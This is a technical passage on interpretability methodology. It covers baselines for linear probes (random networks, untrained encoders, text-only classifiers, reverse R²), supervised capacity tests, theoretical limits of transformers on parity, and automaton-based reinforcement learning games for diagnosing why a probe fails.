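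A random layer can even make a property easier to read. In the earlier example of two units that each hold 0 or 1, no linear probe can predict whether the values differ. Suppose the next layer has random weights, and two of its units compute *g*(0.7*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂) and *g*(0.8*x*₂ − 0.4*x*₁), where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Do the values differ? |
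|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |

A linear probe can now give the right answer by checking whether the sum is above 0.5, even though the network was never trained. Two random units will not always be enough, but a layer with hundreds of them offers many more combinations.

An untrained baseline measures how well a probe can read the concept before the network is trained. The researcher gives the same architecture random weights, runs it on the same inputs and trains a new probe on its activations. The probe score on the trained network minus this baseline score estimates how much the network's training improved the score.

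### Early results with untrained encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) compared sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector, and included untrained networks in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. One encoder read each sentence in both directions with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and kept the highest value that each unit reached. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for five of their ten tasks. The first column of results uses no encoder, only the average of the sentence's word vectors.

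| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether a random word replaced a noun or verb | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

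Training improved the score for top-level phrases by ten points and the score for tense by only 0.3. Tense is easy to read from the words alone because most verbs in a sentence share it. Training also made it much harder to identify individual words.

In the last row, averaged word vectors do little better than chance at detecting a replaced word, but the untrained encoder does as well as the trained one. When Conneau and colleagues used the LSTM's final state instead of each unit's highest value, the untrained score fell to 51.1%. Most of the score therefore comes from a design choice made before training. However, even the "untrained" encoder received pretrained word vectors, so the comparison measures only what training the encoder contributed. *No Training Required* (2019), a later study, found that random encoders did best on tasks that depend on spotting particular words.

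*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) tested an untrained LSTM whose word vectors were also random. Probes trained on all the labelled data predicted parts of speech from it with about 94% accuracy, three points lower than probes on the best trained language model. The difference was eight points on a harder task with 1,327 tags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

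With 1% of the labelled sentences, part-of-speech accuracy on the first recurrent layer fell to 74.5% for the untrained network, below the 81.8% scored by giving each word its most frequent tag. The best language model still reached 94.8%. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was identifying neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which tags. They therefore trained probes to name a neighbouring word. These worked better on the untrained network than on any trained one, so training had made the exact words harder to recover even though it made grammar easier to read.

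This suggests comparing trained and untrained networks with several different numbers of labels, much as Voita and Titov's online code does for real and random labels. But training does not always give an advantage when labels are scarce. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) made the same comparison for networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity. Cutting the labels to 10% improved the pretrained network's score relative to the untrained network's by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 cases, and the pretrained network was ahead in only two of those five.

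### Testing against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false positives in research on neural networks and proposes a hypothesis test that uses results from random networks as the null distribution.

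The researcher chooses a statistic *T*, such as held-out probe accuracy, and calculates its value *T*_obs for the trained network. The next step is to give the same architecture new random weights *B* times and repeat the whole probing procedure on each copy, which produces *B* further values. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with *T* ≥ *T*_obs) / (*B* + 1)

Suppose the trained network's probe has an accuracy of 0.80, and 12 of 100 random networks reach at least 0.80. Then p is 13/101, or about 0.13. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however many random networks are used. A single test can give a p below 0.05 with 20 random networks. Testing 12 layers, with the threshold divided by 12 to correct for multiple tests,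 requires at least 239.

The first experiment used BERT and 1,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. At each layer, a linear probe predicted the label from the average of the token vectors. Every layer of the pretrained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random reinitialisations of BERT, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. The usual comparison with chance would have supported the claim that BERT represents sentiment in every layer, even though probes can reach such scores on an untrained network.

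The result was not significant, but the sample may have been too small or the averaging too crude to reveal a real difference. The trend in the later layers makes this plausible, so the result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

For parts of speech, the experiment used 500 sentences and again 100 random networks. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than against the majority baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that the other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is linearly readable from the token embeddings and remains readable after passing through random layers.

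A third experiment kept the pretrained embeddings of Pythia-160M but randomised its transformer blocks. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² (the share of the variation that a probe predicts) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random block. The fully pretrained model outperformed the partly randomised one by about 25 standard deviations of the null distribution. Its blocks had therefore learned something about location, but much of what the probe read was already in the embeddings.

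A small p-value shows that training probably changed the score, but the change may still be tiny, so its size matters too. Some null models take less compute, such as reinitialising a single block or randomly rotating the activations. A rotation is a poor control for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match, but it can test claims about individual units.

### A drug-discovery model and its untrained copy

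In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) show how a probe can pass a control task and still reveal nothing about training. They studied SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded drug-likeness, a score calculated from a molecule's structure.

In one study, linear probes were trained to predict eleven properties from a network's 256-number vectors for 32,054 molecules. The *R*² was 0.586 for drug-likeness and 0.996 for molecular size. With shuffled labels, the classification probes fell to chance, so the probes trained on the real labels were not just memorising.

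A second control gave the same probes atom counts and structural fingerprints calculated by standard chemistry software instead of the network's vectors. These features predicted drug-likeness slightly better than the vectors did, with an *R*² of 0.612. But when the test molecules had core structures that did not occur in training, the features' *R*² fell to 0.568 while the vectors' barely changed, which put the vectors ahead by 0.019. Without a further control, this lead could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned some general chemistry.

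A S and colleagues then probed the same architecture with random weights. The probe for drug-likeness had an *R*² of 0.581, only 0.005 below its score on the trained network. Training raised *R*² most for flexibility, by 0.036. They concluded that these probes are "insensitive to what training accomplished", and that the scores reflect the architecture and the way it receives information about atoms. But training clearly had an effect, since only the trained network can generate synthesizable molecules with high rewards.

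The untrained comparison used a single random initialisation and was not repeated on unfamiliar core structures. One random network is enough to show that a score of 0.581 does not require training, but it would be much weaker evidence that training had raised a score, because random networks vary. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. A researcher who compared a trained network with only the worse of the two could mistake the effect of an unlucky initialisation for a benefit of training.

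Training can also make a large difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in individual activation dimensions of three language models. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings, which random layers partly preserve.

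### What each baseline removes

The untrained baseline is one of several comparisons, each of which excludes a different explanation.

| Baseline | What it accounts for | What a higher probe score may still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Unequal label frequencies | Anything informative in the input |
| Input-only classifier | Patterns that this classifier can find in the input | Subtler patterns in the input, or processing by an untrained architecture |
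| Embedding layer | Information in individual tokens, including what their embeddings learned | Mixing of tokens by later layers, even with random weights |
| Random weights | What the architecture makes readable without training | Any stage of training, including the embeddings if they were random too |
| Pretrained model before further training | What pretraining already made readable | Any effect of the further training, including ones unrelated to the intended concept |

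Researchers who probe language models often use an input-only classifier because it takes little compute. A common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. For bracket strings, the equivalent classifier receives only symbol counts and positions.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how much a comparison with text-only classifiers can change the interpretation of a probe's score. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and probed its activations just before it began to answer. A probe could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but text features alone reached 95.2%, mainly because nearly all the questions about later events name a year. When predicting whether the answer would be correct, the probe beat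 the best text classifier by only 2.4 points, which was within the variation between test folds. When predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, it won by 7.4 points, about four times that variation. Kazei notes that taking the best of 29 layers but only the best of four text classifiers slightly favours the probe, even if the activations add nothing.

A test set can also use deliberately misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test whether probes can tell what capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which classifies steps in written reasoning, probes beat text classifiers overall, but the text classifier was slightly better at recognising steps that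 break a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases for them.

*Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model's decision about whether to intervene. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probes were only modestly better than a TF-IDF classifier trained on the prompt. Afterwards, they were much better. *Why2Speak* interprets this as decision information appearing during reasoning. That is plausible, but the model had also written text by then that the TF-IDF classifier never received. A classifier that reads the reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

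Sometimes the strongest baseline for a probe is the model's output. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems scored 0.11 higher than TF-IDF on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.033 higher than a predictor based on the model's own uncertainty, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The activations may therefore add little to the information in the output probabilities.

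By the data-processing inequality, a network's activations can't contain more information about a property than the input text does. If a probe on the activations outperforms one on TF-IDF features, that means only that the property is easier to read from the activations than from word counts. It does not show that training is responsible, because layers with random weights might also make the property easier to read.

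Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can also create a false advantage for the probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines whether probes can detect benchmark questions that a model saw in training. Its baseline combines features of the text with averaged token embeddings, which Braun calls the "natural floor" for a claim about a model's representations. In simulations with nothing to detect, increasing the baseline from 96 features to 1,200 lowered its accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, because more features are harder to learn from the same data. This increased the probe's apparent advantage and raised the rate of false detections from 3% to 99%. A baseline therefore needs a similar number of features to the probe and equally careful tuning.

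A pretrained baseline is useful for studying the effects of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a probe on the original model and applies it unchanged to versions with further training. If the probe's accuracy drops, the information may have disappeared or only moved to a different direction in activation space. Training a new probe on the later version can distinguish these cases. Researchers can also follow a property through pretraining, as *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does for moral distinctions. For one of its datasets, the probe must beat TF-IDF by at least ten points at each checkpoint.

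### How much of the representation does the concept occupy?

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a probe's success is not evidence that the network organises its activations around the concept, although it is often taken as such. They use a theorem about random features, which is roughly that a wide enough random network makes almost any smooth function of its input linearly readable. A probe can therefore be highly accurate whether the concept accounts for most of the variation in the activations or is just one of countless things that a linear probe could extract from them.

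They demonstrated this with a simulation in which two hidden numbers determined every input. The inputs passed through a fixed random transformation and then a small network with one hidden layer. With random weights and a width of about 100, a linear probe already recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. To separate the cases, they reversed the prediction and used the hidden numbers *z* to predict the activations *f*:

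reverse *R*² = 1 − E‖*f* − (*Wz* + *μ*)‖² / E‖*f* − E*f*‖²

Here E is the average over inputs, and *W* and *μ* are the best-fitting weights and constants. The fraction is the share of the variation in the activations that *z* cannot predict linearly. At a width of 1,024, reverse *R*² was about 0.2 for the random network. For networks trained to output the hidden numbers, it was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without. Both trained networks had perfect ordinary probe scores, so these scores did not distinguish them.

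Reverse *R*² can be low even when the network stores a concept cleanly. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units with equal variance, and one of them holds the concept. A probe can read the concept perfectly, but the concept explains only 1% of the layer's variation. No other single quantity could explain more, so Kutluozen and colleagues divide reverse *R*² by the highest value possible for those activations, which gives 1 in this example.

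They propose two further measurements, spectral concentration and transfer. Spectral concentration measures how well the concepts predict the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Transfer tests whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

One experiment probed pretrained vision models for the positions of people and animals in artificial scenes drawn in two visual styles. With the same fixed penalty on large probe weights, DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, gave an average *R*² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for its untrained version. When the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, the untrained score doubled to 0.66, so an untuned baseline would have exaggerated the benefit of training.

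Reverse *R*² was 0.18 for the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.02 for its random version. In one of the two styles, these values were 35% and 5% of the possible maximum. When a probe trained on one style was tested on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Training had added information about position, but position did not dominate the activations.

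All six vision transformers tested had a higher reverse *R*² than their random versions on these scenes. Larger DINOv3 models had better probe scores, but position accounted for a smaller share of their variation. Results on other artificial datasets were less consistent. On two of them, pretraining improved DINOv3's ordinary probe score but lowered its reverse *R*², and some comparisons changed sign when the concepts were encoded differently.

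These measurements describe how prominent a concept is, not whether the network learned it. An automaton's state may occupy a small part of a network's activations and still determine every answer. Low scores on the new measurements are therefore evidence against the claim that the activations mainly represent the chosen concepts, but not against the claim that training made those concepts readable.

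### Why a gain from training does not show use

Training can make a property readable as a by-product. Suppose a network learns to report whether a string contains more 1s than 0s by counting the 1s, with a separate unit for each possible count. A linear probe can read the parity of the count by summing the units for odd counts. On long strings, it would probably do much better than a probe of an untrained network. But the network doesn't need parity for its task, because the answer depends only on which symbol is more common.

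Equally accurate probes can also differ in how much their directions affect the network. Kazei trained one refusal probe on a layer's activations before a rescaling step and another on the activations after it. Both predicted refusals equally well, but adding the first probe's direction to the activations changed the model's behaviour only half as much as adding the second's.

A trained network can also depend entirely on a state that was readable before training. In the last-bit task, the state is the current symbol, which a probe can usually read from an untrained network. Training may leave the probe's score unchanged and only change the later layers so that they use the symbol.

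## How can one show that a network could have represented the concept?

An untrained network shows how much of a concept a probe can read before training, but not how much training could add. In the supervised capacity test, researchers therefore train the same architecture directly on the concept. If the network learns it, the architecture cannot be why a probe fails on another network of the same design.

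### Training on the true state

Allchin applies the test to the encoder, the part of an agent's network that turns the symbols so far into activations.

1. Generate sequences by random play, so that every symbol is equally likely at every step.
2. Run the automaton on each sequence and label every position with the true state.
3. Take the encoder with new weights and add an output layer that predicts the state.
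4. Train the encoder and the output layer together on the labels.
5. Measure accuracy on new sequences of the training length, 4 to 32 symbols, and then on sequences of 65 to 128 symbols.

The longer sequences test whether the network has learned a general rule. A network with a separate unit for each count up to 32 could get parity right throughout training and then fail on a string with 33 ones.

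Random play removes exploration as a cause of failure, because the states in the data no longer depend on an agent's choices. In the parity automaton, a single random symbol makes both states equally likely. Random play works less well when a state is hard to reach by chance. A state that requires ten particular bits in a row occurs at only about one position in 1,024, so the network may fail for lack of examples.

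Training with labels at every position removes sparse reward as a possible cause of failure. In Allchin's main experiments, an agent trains on about 384,000 sequences, averaging 18 positions each, and receives one reward per sequence. Labelling every position in the same sequences would give about 6.9 million labels. Each label also applies to a particular position, whereas a reward of 0 at the end of a sequence doesn't show which earlier choice was wrong.

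The encoder must have the same size and inputs as the agent's, because a larger network might succeed where the agent's could not. If the output layer is linear, success also shows that the encoder can store the state in a form that a linear probe can read.

### What three architectures learned

The GRU, which reads the whole sequence, predicted the state with 1.00 accuracy even at four times the training length. It did equally well on the counters that track the remainder after division by *k*, up to *k* = 11. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step. For parity, the update only has to flip one stored bit whenever a 1 arrives, so a network that has learned it can keep applying it to longer strings.

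A multilayer perceptron that receives only the last eight symbols fell to chance on the long sequences. For parity, no training could have prevented this. At position 40, changing the symbol at position 5 reverses the correct answer but leaves the network's input unchanged, so the network must be wrong on one of the two strings. The two strings are equally likely under random play, so its expected accuracy at that position is exactly one half.

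A plain transformer scored only 0.54 on parity at the longer lengths, close to chance, even though it received the whole sequence, so the argument about the window does not explain this result. The cause may be a design choice such as the positional encoding, the numbers that mark each symbol's place. Altabaa and colleagues found that the encoding strongly affects whether a transformer's solution carries over to longer strings, and that different tasks need different encodings.

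### Why a failed test proves little

A successful test proves that suitable weights exist, at least for the tested lengths, and that training with labels can find them. Suitable weights may still exist if the test fails, because a failure shows only that one training procedure, with one dataset, did not find them.

Allchin used an algorithm to infer an automaton from code that validates EAN barcodes. The check multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and requires the total to be divisible by 10. The automaton must track the remainder and which multiplier comes next, which takes 10 × 2 = 20 states. With ten possible digits, there are 200 transitions to learn, compared with four for parity. The default 10,000 samples were too few for the network to learn them. With 104,000 samples, its accuracy was 1.0 at the training length and at longer lengths, so the earlier failure was due to a shortage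 of data rather than the architecture.

Accuracy on the training data can also help explain a failure. If the network fits the training data but fails on new sequences of the same length, more data may help. If it does not fit even the training data, the likelier causes are the optimiser, the training time or the architecture.

Allchin also ran preliminary tests on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models received each step of the task as ordinary text, with arbitrary words in place of the symbols and no statement of the rule, and had to respond without written reasoning. Allchin trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives the recovery, calculated from balanced accuracy, for sequences of 8, 16 and 24 symbols, in that order.

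| Parameters | Parity | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.88, 0.40, 0.32 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.13 |
| 3 billion | 0.68, 0.54, 0.23 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.25, 0.17 | 0.49, 0.30, 0.16 |
| 7 billion | 0.90, 0.41, 0.34 | 0.60, 0.28, 0.23 | 0.57, 0.26, 0.18 | 0.56, 0.26, 0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.66, 0.30, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.34, 0.19 | 0.62, 0.23, 0.17 |

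For *k* = 3, 5 and 7, recovery falls steeply with length, and at 24 symbols the largest model is within 0.04 of the smallest. Allchin treats these values only as lower bounds, so they do not show that the models cannot keep count over 24 symbols. Each value comes from a single run, and LoRA can reach only some of the weights that the architecture allows. On parity, the largest model did much better with 24 symbols than with 16, which suggests that luck in training played a large part.

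One result also suggests that the fine-tuning was a weak test. For *k* = 5 and eight symbols, a linear probe on the frozen 3-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 0.61, where chance is 0.20. That is a recovery of 0.51, and fine-tuning on the true states reached a recovery of only 0.53.

### Proving that no weights would work

Only a proof can establish that an architecture cannot represent a concept, because another training run might succeed even after many have failed. The argument about the eight-symbol window is a simple example of such a proof. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a similar result for transformers with hard attention, in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position.

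The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that the attention heads attend to them. Each activation in the first layer then depends on only a few of the symbols that remain free. Repeating this for each layer gives an output that depends on at most *c* free symbols, where *c* does not grow with string length. In a long enough string, some free symbol therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity, so the transformer must get one of the two strings wrong.

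The theorem assumes that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as strings get longer, and it applies only to sufficiently long strings. Hahn also proved that these transformers cannot recognise Dyck languages. That proof doesn't cover Dyck languages of limited depth, because it fills the first fifth of the string with opening brackets, which makes the nesting depth grow with the string's length. Altabaa and colleagues cite a later theorem which implies that transformers with hard attention can recognise Dyck languages of limited depth if each position attends only to earlier ones.

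Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. For soft attention, Hahn proved only that changing one symbol in a string of length *n* changes the final activation by at most a constant times 1/*n*. A recurrent network has no such limit, since one bit can reverse its stored parity however long the string is. The transformer could still answer every parity question correctly, but its confidence would approach chance as strings grew. Hahn explains that proving limits as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

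### Writing the weights by hand

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes parity, which shows that perfect accuracy is possible. On the string 10110, the transformer works as follows.

1. An attention head averages over all positions, which gives the number of 1s divided by *n*, the length including a start token. Here there are three 1s.
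2. At every position, a feed-forward layer tests whether the position's number equals the number of 1s. Only position 3 passes.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. Comparing them shows that the marked position is odd, so the number of 1s is odd.

The positional encoding already records which positions are odd, so the network can look up the parity of the count instead of computing it. The network made no mistakes in tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

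Its confidence is tiny, as Hahn's result requires. For even *n*, the input to the final sigmoid is 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*² if the count is odd and −2 tanh(*c*)/*n*² if it is even, where *c* controls how sharply the heads separate odd from even positions. Since tanh(*c*) is always below 1, a string with *n* = 100 and an odd count gets a probability of less than 0.50005 of being odd. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations, can raise the confidence to any level. But this works at every length only if layer normalisation omits the small constant that practical implementations include for numerical stability.

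The construction also needs a positional encoding that depends on the length of the string. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of techniques for writing algorithms into transformer weights, that unrestricted dependence on length could allow a transformer to decide undecidable languages. This is because the encoding could contain the answer for each length.

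Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed these unrealistic features. Their four-layer transformer computes parity with soft attention, no layer normalisation and a positional encoding that does not depend on the string's length. They also proved that one layer is never enough. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of symbols in a string that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of the same length. For parity this equals the string's length, *n*, because flipping any symbol changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer it grows only slightly faster than √*n*.

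A sufficiently large transformer with four layers can therefore compute parity. If it fails to learn the task, training has missed weights that exist.

### Why training can miss weights that exist

The theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested were much better at predicting which tasks would be hard for transformers than which would be easy. A prediction of "easy" often rests on a hand-built construction that training may never produce, and sometimes on an upper bound, which means only that the theory does not rule the task out. Predictions of "hard" can also be wrong when a theory assumes the wrong kind of attention. For example, theories based on hard attention predict that transformers cannot decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, but trained transformers learned to do this and also succeeded on longer strings.

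Parity is hard to learn because partial progress brings no benefit. Suppose a network trains on random strings of 32 bits, each with one label. Even if the network correctly combines 31 of the bits, it does no better than chance, because the last bit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* shows that learning can be this hard even when there are no bad local minima. The 2026 paper studies tree-shaped networks that represent parity exactly by combining bits in pairs. From a network that is halfway to learning the parity of *n* bits, a downhill path always exists, but it has order at least *n*/2, meaning roughly that the loss falls with the distance moved raised to that power. For 32 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 0.1¹⁶, far too little to guide gradient descent.

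Transformers have their own difficulties learning parity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the loss for parity oscillates strongly around some of the key weights. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that, on long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, and the paper proves that functions without them are unlearnable for long enough inputs.

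That theorem also covers the much simpler task of reporting a string's first bit. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on this task, they reported difficulty with test strings longer than the training strings, and a small change to the attention scores fixed it. A theorem about long enough inputs may therefore not explain a failure at the lengths in a particular experiment.

Labels at every position make parity far easier for a recurrent network to learn. Each label equals the previous one, flipped if the new symbol is a 1, so the network only has to learn to combine two bits and repeat the operation. The GRU's success in the capacity test therefore doesn't show that it could learn parity from one label per string, let alone from an occasional reward.

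### Can reinforcement learning reduce what a network can learn?

The capacity test starts from new weights. An agent's weights change throughout training, and they can become harder to adapt. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, called this capacity loss. They measure a network's capacity by its average error after a fixed amount of further training on a randomly chosen target function *f*:

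C = E_*f* E_*x* (*g*_θ′(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²

Here *g*_θ′(*x*) is the network's output for input *x* after the further training. A higher C means less capacity, and C depends on the network's weights before that training.

Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to reproduce the outputs of a random network. They then replaced the random network with a new one and continued training, repeating this until each network had trained on 30 targets. The error rose from target to target, especially for small networks, while networks with about a million parameters got better at fitting new targets. They also copied agents at different stages of learning Atari games and trained each copy for 50,000 steps on random targets. In most games, copies from later stages fit these targets modestly less well.

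The loss of capacity was greatest in games with sparse rewards, where an agent's activations could collapse until they were nearly the same for different situations. One agent playing a variant of Pong began to learn only after recovering from such a collapse. Keeping some of the network's outputs close to their initial values reduced this loss and improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards.

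Allchin's tasks also have sparse rewards, but the evidence from the Atari agents does not transfer directly. Those agents learn to predict future reward, so their targets shift as their predictions improve, while most of Allchin's agents use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy itself. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar loss in PPO, and its extent depended on how random the policy was. But their agents choose from a continuous range of actions, while Allchin's choose from a few symbols.

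Later research usually calls the problem loss of plasticity. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to simulated control tasks and found the loss most pronounced early in training. In their most challenging noisy settings, however, the main cause of failure was instability in the agent's estimates of future reward rather than plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown. It defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised network.

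This definition suggests extending the capacity test by running the supervised training twice with the same data and budget, once from new weights and once from the agent's final weights. If only the run from new weights reaches high accuracy, reinforcement learning has made the network less able to learn the state. If both runs do, the agent's network could still have learned the state with better training.

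### Comparing learning methods on the same data

One can also compare supervised learning and reinforcement learning without probes. In *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026) studied programs that choose which of five models should predict whether a student will drop out of an edX course. In their main setting, the best single model was right 76.2% of the time and none of the programs they trained did better, although always choosing the best model for each student would have given 82.5%.

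To find out why, Crosse and colleagues trained several programs on the same stored data. The one trained by supervised imitation of the best choices reached 75.2%, and those trained by reinforcement learning reached between 74.3% and 75.3%. Supervised imitation does not depend on a reward, so the similar results suggested that the problem lay in the description of the students rather than the learning method. Students with similar descriptions often had different best models. On average, only 38.8% of a student's ten nearest neighbours in the data had the same best model as that student.

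Allchin's experiments often show the opposite pattern, where a network learns the state from labels but not from reward. This suggests that the training explains the failure, because the architecture and the observations were sufficient to learn the state.

The conclusion about edX is less secure because, as with a failed capacity test, another architecture might find a pattern that all of these programs missed. However, ten times as much training data only brought the supervised program level with the best single model. The labels were also partly arbitrary, since at least two models were right in 77.8% of the stored examples but the label named only the one that gave the true outcome the highest probability. Every choice was a separate decision with an immediate reward, so the comparison could not reveal the difficulty of learning from a reward that arrives many steps later.

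## When a trained agent's probe fails, what went wrong?

Allchin's GRU learns the state of every counter when it trains on labels, but when the same GRU trains on reward, a probe often recovers little of that state. Since the architecture can learn the state, something went wrong in training. A probe alone doesn't show how much this matters, because an agent might play well without the state or badly with it. Allchin therefore compares each agent's reward with the best achievable score, which can be calculated exactly for these tasks.

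### A game with a known best score

In these games, the agent picks each symbol with probability *c*; otherwise the symbol is random. The reward is 1 if the hidden automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The agent observes all the symbols, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain, but never the automaton's state. Most experiments use *c* = 0.5 and train on games of 4 to 32 steps.

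Let V(*q*, *r*) be the highest possible probability of ending in an accepting state, starting from state *q* with *r* steps left. One can calculate it backwards from the end of the game:

V(*q*, 0) = 1 if *q* is accepting, and 0 otherwise

V(*q*, *r*) = *c* · max over *a* of V(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1) + (1 − *c*) · average over *a* of V(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1)

The first term covers the case where the agent has control and picks the best symbol *a*. The second covers a random symbol.

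In the parity game, the agent wins if the number of 1s is even. With one step left, one symbol wins and the other loses, whichever state the automaton is in. The agent picks the winning symbol if it has control, and a random symbol wins half the time:

V(even, 1) = V(odd, 1) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

With two steps left, both symbols lead to a state worth 0.75, so the value is again 0.75, as it is for any longer game. Random play wins half its games. Allchin divides an agent's success rate by the best achievable rate, so an optimal agent has a normalised reward of 1 and random play has 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. An agent that scores 0.67 on this task has learned nothing useful, though the score may look respectable.

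Only the last symbol matters in the parity game, but the agent must know the parity of everything before it to choose correctly. The agent wins the counter games, which Allchin calls mod_3, mod_5 and so on, if the final remainder is 0. These games also require some planning. In mod_3, for example, neither symbol leads from remainder 2 to remainder 0, so the agent has to avoid having remainder 2 just before the last symbol. Random play gets a normalised reward of 0.48 on mod_3.

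Some automata make poor tests because random play already does as well as possible. For example, one automaton accepts any string that contains 0010, and most long random strings contain it. Allchin leaves such tasks out.

### From three measurements to a verdict

The probe shows whether the state is readable from the trained agent, the supervised capacity test shows whether its architecture could have represented the state, and the normalised reward shows how well the agent plays. The table gives the conclusions these three results support, with the thresholds Allchin used in the largest experiment.

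| Probe recovery | Capacity test | Normalised reward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | Passed | At least 0.85 | Solved |
| At least 0.5 | Passed | Below 0.85 | Planning gap |
| Below 0.5 | Passed | Any | Perception gap |
| Below 0.5 | Not passed | Any | No verdict |

The EAN barcode automaton shows why the last row matters in practice. At first, it was unclear whether the agent's low probe score came from its training or its architecture. Allchin then repeated the capacity test with more data and the GRU passed, so the verdict changed to a perception gap.

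The EAN agent's probe gap was 0.03. Its normalised reward was 0.18, no better than chance. A random string passes the checksum one time in ten. The best possible agent always passes when it supplies the last digit, because one of the ten digits always completes the checksum, and passes one time in ten otherwise. It supplies the last digit half the time, so its overall pass rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Random play therefore has a normalised reward of 0.1/0.55 = 0.18. To do better, the agent would have to know the running total.

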